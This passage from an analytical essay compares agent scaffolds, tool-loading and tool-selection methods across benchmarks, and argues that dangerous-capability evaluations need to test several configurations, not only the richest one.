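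| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-e2B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

Both longer prompts include the whole task from the light one, so this directly compares richer configurations with a poorer one. Gemini failed 18 times with the longer prompts, always because its output was in the wrong format. Cho suggests that the prescribed stages led it to describe its work in prose when the task called for structured data. On tasks that only required editing or repairing a file, Gemini succeeded every time with all three prompts.

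Each figure in the table comes from a single run of 24 tasks, so most of the differences are unreliable. The interval around Gemini's 58.3 per cent, for instance, runs from 37 to 78. The differences for Gemini and Qwen3.5-2B, the smaller Qwen model, are large enough to take seriously. Gemini did best with almost no instructions, while Qwen3.5-2B completed no tasks without them.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

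Dai and colleagues propose an "Agent Complexity Law", according to which the performance gap between simple and complex agents shrinks as models improve, until it is negligible. They built a light scaffold called Lita, with a few general tools for editing, searching and running code, and a version with only a terminal. Their comparison on SWE-bench Verified includes these results:

| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Lita | Lita, terminal only |
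|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6% | 39.6% | 35.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8% | 67.6% | 62.6% | 55.2% |

The pattern is too inconsistent to be called a law. Mini-SWE-agent fits it well, with its gap to OpenHands falling from 9.0 points to 5.2, 3.2 and 0.2. Lita fits less well, because its gap stays between 5 and 6 points for the three Claude models. The terminal-only version falls further behind, from 9.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12.6 with Opus 4.

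The last row also shows that the number of tools explains little about the scores. Mini-SWE-agent and the terminal-only Lita both give the model only a command line, yet Opus 4 scored 12.4 points higher with mini-SWE-agent. Dai and colleagues say that mini-SWE-agent's prompt contains handwritten rules that partly encode how to solve these tasks.

Later studies partly support the law. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran models in seven scaffolds and found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. *Pairing Matters* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could change a lightweight model's score by up to 44 points. But on the harder questions, the strongest Claude model depended on its scaffold the most, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend on it less. Claude Opus 5, an even stronger model, solved almost twice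 as many of Li and colleagues' tasks in OpenHands as in Pi.

These results may differ because some models had more room to improve than others. A model that already solves 95 per cent of a benchmark can't gain much from a better scaffold. On harder tasks, the same model may still need help with long histories, stalled commands or mistakes in its plan. If so, the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds shrinks as models get better at one benchmark, and might reappear on a harder one.

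### Where scaffolding helps most

The most striking recent gain is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard scaffold, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9 per cent with a scaffold that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

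The Foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure for comparing Astra with other models, but it is 37 points too low for a tester who wants to know the most Astra can do. The hotel-bill agent also did much better when its scaffold deleted old form snapshots and summarised the deleted steps. In both cases, the scaffold managed a long history for the model. Liu and Han cite a similar result for a small model with room for only 20,000 tokens, whose score nearly doubled with a package for managing context.

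Web browsing used to be another clear case of scaffolds helping. Guo and colleagues report that on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, GPT-4o scored 13.1 per cent in the basic setup and between 19.2 and 54.6 per cent with various scaffolds, though they warn that the systems also differed in prompts, search budgets and other details. Much of the gain probably came from scaffolds that presented web pages in a form the model could use and helped it recover from mistakes. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one may gain less.

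A scaffold can also make up for a model's smaller size. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems designed scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. GPT-5.4-mini did better with every one of these scaffolds than alone, and with many of them it beat the larger GPT-5.4 alone. A scaffold based on human ideas did better still.

### Why elaborate scaffolds often add so little

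Noise accounts for many of the reported gains and losses, which is why so many scaffolds do better in one study and worse in the next. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. But noise can't explain a difference as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3.

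Another possibility is that models learn in training to work in particular scaffolds. Liu and Han report that models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. A model trained mainly in a simple loop might therefore do worse in an elaborate scaffold. But if familiarity were decisive, models would do best in their developers' own scaffolds, and they often don't. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra never did best in OpenAI's Codex.

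A scaffold's instructions may also become outdated. A rule that stopped an older model from making a common mistake can hold back a newer one that no longer makes it. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and on the 45 hard tasks it scored within one task of its result in the current release, so the old instructions seem to have done little harm. They also cite a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, which found that, with the model held fixed, scores did not improve significantly while token use nearly doubled.

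There is better evidence that designers tune scaffolds to particular benchmarks. Dai and colleagues report that OpenHands' prompts for SWE-bench contain hints on how to solve its problems. On a different set of programming exercises, without those hints, OpenHands lost its lead over Lita and did slightly worse than Lita with six of eight models. Most of these differences were below 2 points, so they mainly show that the lead didn't carry over. *Claw-SWE-Bench* tested a method that improves scaffolds automatically, but it improved and scored them on the same tasks, so the gains are hard to compare with other results.

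The best-documented causes are ordinary faults in how a scaffold connects the model to its task, such as Pi's missing time limit and OpenCode's handling of truncated responses. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that several scaffolds started software tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused errors and repeated retries. Liu and Han point to a scaffold in *Claw-SWE-Bench* that scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. That 54-point difference is larger than the difference between any two scaffolds in these comparisons. A tester who gets a surprisingly low score should therefore check for such faults before concluding that the scaffold is too simple, too elaborate or wrong for the model.

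## Methods that make extra tools easier to ignore

The dominance proof relies on a policy that deletes unneeded tool schemas before it acts. Real models ignore these schemas inconsistently, so engineers try to make them easier to ignore, though none of their methods makes disposal entirely free. They can keep the schemas out of the prompt, pick a short menu of tools for each task, write clearer descriptions, or train the model to find and choose tools.

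### Loading tools on demand

Under the plain agent cycle, a model has to read every tool on its menu. *Tool search with deferred loading* removes that requirement. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, describes one version:

1. The operator registers every tool and marks most of them as deferred.
2. The prompt contains only the tools that aren't deferred, plus one extra tool that searches the catalog.
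3. When the model needs something, it writes a search query.
4. The search tool compares the query with the names and descriptions in the catalog and returns the closest matches, typically three to five.
5. Anthropic's interface adds the full schemas of those tools to the prompt, and the model calls one as usual.

In Anthropic's example, a set of more than 50 tools brings the prompt to about 77,000 tokens before any work begins. Tool search cuts this to about 8,700, a reduction of 89 per cent, although Anthropic's post gives it as 85 per cent. Schemas that the model never loads take up no room and can't distract it, so tool search comes close to restoring free presence and inert presence.

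Anthropic also reports better accuracy in its internal tests with large catalogs:

| Model | All tools in the prompt | Tool search | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.0% | 74.0% | 25.0 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% | 8.6 | 42% |

Tool search gained about two thirds fewer points with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4, mainly because Opus 4.5 made fewer errors to begin with. It removed a similar share of the errors for both models. Opus 4.5 with every tool in its prompt also did better than Opus 4 with tool search, so changing the model helped more than adding tool search.

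These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company doesn't disclose the number of tasks, the size of the catalog, the margin of error or how often the search missed the right tool. A gain of 8.6 points would be little more than one standard error with 50 tasks and nearly four with 500.

OpenAI tested tool search with a later model, GPT-5.4, on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected. VentureBeat reports that tool search cut total token use by 47 per cent while accuracy stayed the same. GPT-5.4 may have made few selection errors even with every tool in its context, or tool search may have prevented some errors and caused as many new ones by failing to find needed tools. The reported figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

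Searching for tools adds a step and some delay, and Anthropic expects it to help little with fewer than ten tools. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded and describing in the model's instructions the kinds of tools it can search for. Without that description, the model may not search for a tool it needs, because nothing in its context indicates that the tool exists.

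Other systems deal with this problem by keeping short summaries in the prompt. The design in *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) keeps a summary of about 40 tokens for every tool, or 4,800 tokens for 120 tools, and adds full schemas only for the tools likely to be needed. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that sees a summary of each server and loads a server's schemas when it selects that server. This cut the tools' share of the context budget at start-up from 40 per cent to under 5 per cent. Hermes, one of the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, switches to tool search only when the schemas of its connected tools would fill more than 10 per cent of the context window, so it avoids the extra step when the catalog is small.

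### What a shortlist leaves out

Any method that shows the model only some of the tools can hide the one it needs. The chance of a correct selection is then the product of two probabilities: that the needed tool is on the list, and that the model picks it from there. The experiment with 370 functions by Repantis and colleagues measured both for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For every 100 queries, the results were:

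| Tools shown | Right tool missing | Wrong tool chosen | Right tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 |
| 1.7 on average | 27.2 | 4.2 | 68.6 |
| 2.2 on average | 23.1 | 5.2 | 71.7 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 10.9 | 73.3 |

Shortening the list from five tools to one eliminated all 10.9 errors of choice but added 19.2 errors of omission. In a related test on the same catalog, a longer list of 50 tools included the right one for 90.8 per cent of the queries, but Sonnet would have to choose correctly from those 50 about 81 per cent of the time to match its result with five.

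A perfect selector would restore dominance, so the agent would do at least as well with the larger set of tools as with the original 8. Whenever those 8 were best for a task, the selector would offer exactly those, and the model would get the same prompt as before. The selector would offer a different menu only when that helped. In the proof, the policy ignores unhelpful tools. Here the scaffold would remove them first, so it would not matter if the model was bad at ignoring them.

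For a real selector, suppose the model picks the right tool with probability q from the full menu, and with probability s from a shortlist that includes it. If the shortlist omits the right tool with probability m, it helps only when

(1 − m) · s > q.

| Correct from the full menu (q) | Correct from the shortlist (s) | Omissions at which the shortlist stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 44% |
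| 80% | 95% | 16% |
| 96% | 99% | 3% |

The model in *RAG-MCP* chose so badly from the full list of tools that even a poor shortlist could help it. A model that rarely chooses the wrong tool has little to gain from a shortlist, and would do worse with one that omits the right tool one time in twenty. A search program that helps one model can therefore hurt a later model that chooses more accurately.

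The formula assumes that an omission always ends in failure, as it did when Xu and colleagues gave models a fixed list of 16 tools. If the model can search again, some omissions only cause a delay. Suppose a selector misses the right tool 5 per cent of the time, and the model notices and finds it four times out of five. The effective omission rate is then 1 per cent, which is low enough for even the strongest model in the table. Tool search has this advantage over a fixed shortlist. Short summaries of the hidden tools should help the model notice what is missing.

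### Six filters on the same tasks

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolMenuBench*, compared several ways of building the menu. They gave seven models simulated calendar, email, file and contact tasks, with catalogs of 25, 100 and 250 tools. The main comparison covers 630 runs for each method:

| What the model saw | Tools per step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full catalog | 125 | 32.1% | 2.78 |
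| The 10 best keyword matches | 9.5 | 22.4% | 2.59 |
| The 5 best keyword matches | 4.8 | 22.1% | 2.56 |
| Tools whose requirements were met | 26.0 | 24.0% | 3.40 |
| Tools on some path to the goal | 26.2 | 24.0% | 3.40 |
| The tool for the next step | 0.99 | 85.7% | 0.53 |

As in Babu and Iyer's earlier study, every shorter menu did worse than the full one except the menu with a single tool.

The winning filter is Babu and Iyer's own method, the planning program from that earlier study. The benchmark gives the program records of what each tool requires and produces, and a precise description of the current state, so the filter is close to a perfect selector. Real catalogs rarely include such records, and a selector that had to infer them would make mistakes. Babu and Iyer also didn't test search by meaning, a common alternative to keyword matching.

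The 85.7 per cent figure averages very different results. When they saw only the next tool, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed every task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.2 per cent and averaged 1.17 wrong calls per task. A model that sees only the tool it needs can hardly choose the wrong one, so Sonnet's failures probably have another cause, such as malformed calls. The same problem may have lowered its scores with the longer menus, which would make choosing a tool look harder than it is.

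### Copilot's smaller menu

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, gives the model a short menu of tools and lets it open groups of other tools when it needs them. *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* describes how GitHub cut the default menu in the VS Code editor from about 40 built-in tools to 13, including tools for reading and editing files, searching the code and running commands. The others went into four groups, such as one for notebooks and one for testing. GitHub used data on usage and performance to choose the 13 tools that help with the most tasks.

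The agent's success rate was 2 to 5 percentage points lower with the full set of built-in tools than with a smaller set, on benchmarks including SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs. With the full set, it ignored explicit instructions, used tools incorrectly and made unnecessary calls. Ignoring instructions is a failure of inert presence, because instructions have nothing to do with which tool is best. The smaller set also shortened the average response time by 400 milliseconds.

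These are again company figures. GitHub tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but doesn't report separate results for each model and benchmark, the number of runs or a margin of error. A loss of 2 points could easily be noise. The post also gives the same range, 2 to 5 points, as the gain from all of its changes together, so the effect of the smaller menu alone is unclear.

Another change deals with tools from MCP servers, which can number in the hundreds. Copilot groups them by similar meaning, and at first the model had to guess which group to open. If a user asked it to fix a bug and merge the result into another branch, it might open the search, documentation and local version-control groups before it found the merge tool. GitHub therefore added a program that first compares the request with every tool and then offers the model the ones it is likely to need.

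In GitHub's benchmarks, this program had the needed tool ready 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent when a language model chose the tools and 69.0 per cent with the default list. GitHub gives the improvement over the default list as 27.5 points, but the difference between its figures is 25.5.

If misses are independent, a 94.5 per cent success rate means that a task needing ten tool calls will have the right tool ready every time in only 57 per cent of runs. In the rest, the model has to open a group itself at least once. According to GitHub, this adds a round trip and a small chance of failure each time, but the tool is still available.

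### Better tools and worse reviews

The instructions that accompany a menu of tools can also cause trouble. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes an agent that checks proposed code changes for problems. The agent had its own tools for listing folders, searching files and reading code. GitHub replaced them with `glob`, `grep` and `view`, which were better-maintained tools from Copilot's command-line assistant. It expected the reviews to improve, but in its benchmarks they cost more and caught fewer problems.

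In the recorded runs, the agent searched broadly, guessed at file paths, opened large amounts of code and carried all of it forward in its prompt. The new tools came with instructions written for a general programming assistant, which may need to understand a whole project before changing it, but a reviewer usually needs only a few lines near the change.

GitHub kept the tools and rewrote the instructions. The agent now had to start from the change, form a specific question, find candidate files with `glob` and `grep`, and use `view` only once it knew which lines it needed. If it guessed a wrong path, it had to search for the right one instead of trying a neighbouring path. It made about as many tool calls as before but used more of them on relevant code.

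In production, the average review cost about 20 per cent less than in a control group. GitHub says quality stayed the same, but in its more detailed statement it says only that it saw no drop serious enough to stop the release. It doesn't disclose the size of the original loss, which model it used or how many reviews were in the benchmark.

GitHub replaced the old tools instead of adding to them, so the dominance proof did not guarantee an improvement. But the case shows that a bad result with new tools may come from the accompanying text. The remedy was also specific to the job, because similar instructions produced no comparable gain in the command-line assistant.

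### Rewriting the descriptions

Engineers can automate this kind of rewriting. In *JTPRO*, Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues (2026) start with a set of requests labelled with the correct tool calls. They run the agent on a small batch and give its mistakes to a second model, which proposes changes to the general instructions and to the descriptions of the tools involved. If the changes improve the results, the program tests them on separate examples and keeps the best version, without changing the agent's model.

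In one case, the agent confused `get_all_countries` with `get_countries_list`. Under the revised descriptions, the agent was to use `get_countries_list` for questions about investing and `get_all_countries` for everything else. JTPRO doesn't merge such tools, because a company's other software may depend on them. Where merging is possible, it is a more direct remedy. *ToolScope* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) combines it with filtering.

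Ghoshal and colleagues tested JTPRO with about 500 and about 1,000 tools in the prompt. A call counted as correct only if the tool and all its parameters were right:

| Model | 500 tools, before | 500 tools, after | 1,000 tools, before | 1,000 tools, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 74.4% | 62.4% | 73.6% |
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 65.3% | 51.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.0% | 69.4% | 58.2% | 63.6% |

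Every score rose, but the models didn't consistently become better at ignoring the extra 500 tools. With the new descriptions, the drop from doubling the catalog shrank from 8 points to less than one for o3-mini but grew from 2 points to 6 for GPT-4o mini. The test had only 121 questions, so differences of a few points are uncertain. Doubling the catalog made almost no difference to GPT-5's score before or after the change, which suggests that its 11-point gain came from clearer descriptions in general.

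Results on two other sets of tools support this reading. Without JTPRO, GPT-5 chose the right tool 94 per cent of the time from a set of 124 business tools that take many parameters, but only 71 per cent of its calls were entirely correct. JTPRO raised the share of entirely correct calls to 85 per cent, mostly by correcting parameters, using four training and four validation examples per tool. On a set of 1,138 tools, with about three calls per request, JTPRO raised GPT-5's score only from 28.8 to 33.6 per cent.

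The method's main drawback is that it needs labelled examples, 275 of them in the test with 500 and 1,000 tools. Ghoshal and colleagues also didn't test tasks in which one call depends on the result of another. Part of the gain may come from learning a benchmark's conventions, since an agent can hardly guess that one list of countries is meant for investors. A rule learned this way could help a company with its own tools, but it wouldn't carry over to anyone else's.

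### Training a model to search

With thousands of tools, even short summaries take up too much room, so the model has to search well. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to do this. The model can search up to eight times, gets five tool descriptions each time, and then selects a set of tools. Early in training, each search covers only one category, such as sports or finance, so the model has to distinguish similar tools. A search can earn a reward by finding a needed tool for the first time. The final selection can earn one only if the searches found every needed tool, so that the model isn't rewarded for lucky guesses.

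The main test used a catalog of 16,000 tools:

| Model | Needed tools found by searching | Needed tools selected | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 72.4% | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 68.0% | 51.1% | 27.8% |

The untrained model found most of the tools it needed and then failed to select them. After training, its searches missed slightly more of these tools, but it made far fewer mistakes in selection. Ordinary training on correct answers, a simpler method, produced most of this gain. With it, the same model selected exactly the right set 25.0 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5, without special training for the task, reached 33.6 per cent.

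The trained Qwen model did no better with a smaller catalog. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps with 457 functions, it selected 44.4 per cent of the needed tools, up from 26.3 before training. When GPT-5 mini carried out the tasks with the tools Qwen had selected, the completion rate rose from 13.3 to 33.4 per cent. The tasks differ from those in the main test, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of catalog size, but 457 functions were clearly enough to make the model miss many of the tools it needed.

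Search programs may miss the right tool more often when they handle ordinary requests. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard search tests based on ToolBench, a large collection of tools and tasks, use long, fully specified requests. ToolSearcher's main test is a version of ToolBench. A user who writes only "sort out Friday's meeting" gives a search program much less to match against the catalog.

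## What a test of the richest configuration can show

An operator who finds that an agent does better with 13 tools than with 40 can switch to the smaller menu. A safety tester has less control, because other people will choose the configurations in which the model runs. The tester would therefore like to draw a conclusion about all of them from a single test:

1. In the richest configuration, the model scored below the *danger threshold*, the score at which its developer would treat it as having a dangerous ability.
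2. In any poorer configuration, the model would score no higher.
3. The model is therefore below the threshold in every configuration.

Step 2 assumes that a model actually scores at least as high in a richer configuration, but the proof shows this only for the highest score achievable in each configuration. The richest configuration may therefore not be the strongest. GLM-5.3-Flash, for instance, scored up to 29 points lower in richer scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent.

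The inference can also go wrong when the richest configuration has the highest score. Suppose a tester has ten hacking tasks and sets the threshold at five. The model solves four with every tool and the largest budgets, and three in a plain configuration. But two of those three are tasks it failed in the richest configuration. An attacker who uses whichever configuration suits the task can then solve six of the ten, although neither configuration reached the threshold.

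Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is much easier than showing that it doesn't, because success in one configuration is enough. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. By OpenAI's definition, this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step. That conclusion would hold even if Astra failed in a hundred other configurations. The claim that a model is below the threshold, however, covers every configuration a user might set up.

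### Five scaffolds on the same 300 faults

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, give an idea of how much a tester could miss by running only the strongest configuration. They compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all with GPT-4o, on 300 software faults from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite:

- The best scaffold solved 147.
- The other four solved between 102 and 119 each.
- At least one of the five solved 184.
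- All five solved the same 52.

The best scaffold therefore missed 37 faults that GPT-4o solved with another scaffold. Hao and colleagues attribute all 37 to the design of the scaffolds. But five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more faults in total than any one run, because a model doesn't solve the same tasks every time.

A rough calculation suggests that chance could explain the whole gap. When Liu and Han repeated runs with nothing changed, the outcome differed on a median of 13 per cent of tasks. Suppose the best scaffold here varies as much, which would be 39 of the 300 tasks, and that all the variation comes from tasks it solves half the time. Two runs would disagree on half of these uncertain tasks, so there must be 78 of them. One run would fail about 39 of the 78, and four more runs would solve about 37 of those failures (15/16) at least once.

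The exact match is a coincidence. Four more runs would add only 24 tasks if the uncertain tasks succeed 80 per cent of the time, and 58 tasks if they succeed 20 per cent of the time. Liu and Han also tested newer models on harder tasks, so their results may not carry over to GPT-4o. If repeating a run of GPT-4o changed only 5 per cent of outcomes, and the uncertain tasks succeeded half the time, four more runs would add about 14 tasks and the scaffolds would account for most of the gap.

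The scaffolds certainly differ in some ways, since the best one's lead of 28 tasks over the second-best is too large to be luck. Under the 13 per cent assumption, five runs of the best scaffold would also all succeed on about 110 tasks. That is far more than the 52 that all five scaffolds solved, though partly because the other four are weaker. It is still unclear whether the weaker scaffolds solved any task that the best one couldn't have solved on a second or third try. Running the best scaffold four more times and comparing the total number of tasks solved across its five runs with 184 would answer this.

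Either way, a tester who reports 147 tasks understates what a user with five tries could achieve by 37 tasks. To close the gap, the tester needs more runs of the same configuration if the cause is chance, or more configurations if the cause is the scaffolds.

There is clearer evidence that different configurations suit different kinds of task. In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini on 13 sets of tasks with several methods of prompting it or improving its scaffold. These are three of the methods on three of the sets:

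| Method | Number theory | NumPy programming | Cleaning and reshaping data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91.9 | 62.0 | 42.8 |
| Automatic rewriting of the prompt | 100.0 | 71.0 | 18.6 |
| Lessons from past attempts | 90.3 | 68.5 | 47.5 |

A tester who saw only the first two columns would choose the rewritten prompts and underestimate the model's ability to clean data by more than half. The lead in number theory is small. The scores are consistent with a test of 62 questions, so the gap of 8 points would be five questions. The deficit in data cleaning is much larger, since the other seven methods that Hao and colleagues compared with their own scored between 38.0 and 47.5 on that task.

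### What developers and evaluators commit to

For some time, evaluators have recommended testing several configurations. In guidelines from 2024, METR advised giving a model the best available scaffold and tools, but also running several versions of the agent and using the one that does best. Evaluators who run only some of the versions should justify their choice.

METR also recognises in its guidelines that one agent may not be best at everything. It calls a failure a "tradeoff" if it is easy to fix on one task but the fix may cause failures on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, or use one tool too often relative to another. Evaluators may fix such a failure when it appears in the test, which amounts to choosing a configuration for each task, or they may make a reasonable effort to fix it on practice tasks and count any remaining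 failures in the test as real. If a run stops early because someone set the wrong token or time limit, METR recommends fixing the limit and rerunning the task, or even counting the run as a success. METR had not tested the whole method and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tries to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best scaffolds available and the "highest-capability tier of system settings". It adjusts the effort to the access users will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

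Still, if a model stays below preset levels on OpenAI's automated tests, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. When OpenAI finds that a model is below the "High" threshold, it ordinarily applies that finding to versions it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from the model, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in ability. Distilling means training a new model on an existing one's outputs, and quantising means storing a model's weights less precisely.

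OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It repeats the lower-bound wording and adds safety margins. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. It also thinks some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI was still using the older framework when it rated Astra in September, but a new version is on the way, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

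Developers can follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories accept that they should assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including after its release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both what misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Possible measures include fine-tuning and adapting test-time compute, scaffolds, tools and prompts. Most people will use a model in an ordinary product with moderate budgets, so a developer who tests only the richest configuration hasn't matched the expected use.

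Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, relies on Risk Reports and provides for external reviewers. These reviewers are well placed to ask which configurations a developer left out.

OpenAI doesn't claim in either framework that richer configurations dominate poorer ones, and the EU requirement doesn't depend on that claim. METR's advice to run several versions makes sense only if nobody can tell in advance which is strongest. In practice, OpenAI's approach comes close to assuming dominance. It expects higher scores later because of progress in scaffolds and elicitation, but doesn't mention that a simpler configuration might do better today. Its examples of changes that may call for new tests are also all additions: fine-tuning, released weights and significant new features. If "highest-capability tier" means the settings with the most tools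 and compute, OpenAI assumes that more is better. But the phrase could also mean whichever settings produce the best results, and OpenAI would have to compare several to find those.

### Attackers who look for the best configuration

A defender of the single test could reply that a skilled attacker would remove any tool that made the model perform worse. The risk then depends on the best result anyone can get from the model, not on poor results in badly designed configurations. A capable test team would look for that best result too.

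This is a good argument for searching for the strongest configuration, but it gives no reason to assume that the richest one is the strongest. An attacker who removes unhelpful tools is comparing configurations, which a single test of the richest one doesn't do. The attacker doesn't need much expertise to do this. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 study the records of about 20 practice tasks of each kind and rewrite the scaffold to suit them. The resulting scaffolds were best or tied for best on all 13 sets of tasks. But when the weaker GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, its scaffolds failed to beat human-designed ones in most fields.

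Calling this best result a "ceiling" is also misleading, because an attacker has to use the actual model, not a perfect policy. Fine-tuning narrows the gap between the two, because it changes the model's policy and can teach it to ignore surplus tools. The single test is therefore easiest to defend if the tester fine-tunes the model in the richest configuration on tasks like those in the test. If the gap becomes small, a poorer configuration can do only slightly better. However, fine-tuning needs examples of success, and testers have none for kinds of attack that haven't been discovered yet.

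In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that tests could in principle measure the risk of misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune. They lose these advantages if the developer releases the model's weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state with large resources, whose abilities are secret.

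The least skilled users may matter too. A novice who wants help with a weapon will probably use an ordinary chat product, which may be a plain configuration that the tester never ran. If the model does better there than in the tester's elaborate configuration, the novice gets more help than the tester did, without having to search for a better setup.

### Whether any test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that tests can't establish any upper bound on a model's abilities. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but we have no principled way to tell whether a failure reflects the model or the elicitation. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws. At first the model exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. With a scaffold from a later project called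 Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent in one attempt and 100 per cent in several.

They add that a model may lack one part of a dangerous skill and pick it up from examples in its prompt. A tester who finds each part of the skill only half-developed can't predict whether this will happen. The problem is worse when a model acts on its own than when people misuse it, because people can misuse only the abilities they can elicit, while the model might use abilities that no human evaluator has managed to bring out.

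Although GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, the example still shows that a later scaffold can overturn a low score. The first testers couldn't have run a scaffold that didn't exist yet. But a tester who has 40 tools and a planner can run the model today without the planner or with half of the tools. Testers can therefore collect the missing evidence on simpler configurations now.

They can't close it completely. If a tester picks 59 of the 15,360 configurations in the earlier example at random and none crosses the threshold, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all the configurations would. More than 700 could still cross it, and an attacker needs only one. Testing a single configuration repeatedly also leaves some doubt. If a model fails a task 50 times out of 50, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is no higher than 5.8 per cent. At that rate,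 someone with 20 attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test proves an upper bound, but low scores from varied configurations can still be good evidence that an agent can't reach a threshold if they fall far below it. Suppose two independent teams try ten quite different configurations, none scores above 10 per cent, and the threshold is 50. A simpler configuration that reached 50 would have to differ from all ten in some way that both teams overlooked. If the best score were 45, a small improvement in the scaffold would be enough to reach the threshold. METR suggested checking for missed improvements by having a second team try to improve significantly on the first team's result.

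### Testing several configurations

A tester with a limited budget could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the tasks into a practice set and a test set, and choose configurations using only the practice set.
2. Run the richest configuration and record how each failed run ended. If many hit a limit, raise it and run them again.
3. Run a plain configuration, with the basic agent cycle and a few general tools.
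4. Remove components from the richest configuration and add them to the plain one, in groups as well as singly.
5. Run the best few configurations several times on the test set.
6. Report the results for every configuration, along with its tools, effort level, token budgets and number of attempts.

Removing one component at a time, the obvious way to carry out the fourth step, makes poor use of the runs. Suppose there are 50 practice tasks and six components to check, such as a planner, a document collection and a set of specialised tools. Testing the planner means comparing 50 runs of the richest configuration with 50 runs of the same configuration without the planner. If success rates are near 50 per cent and the outcomes are independent, the standard error of the difference is 10 points, so only very large effects could be distinguished from chance.

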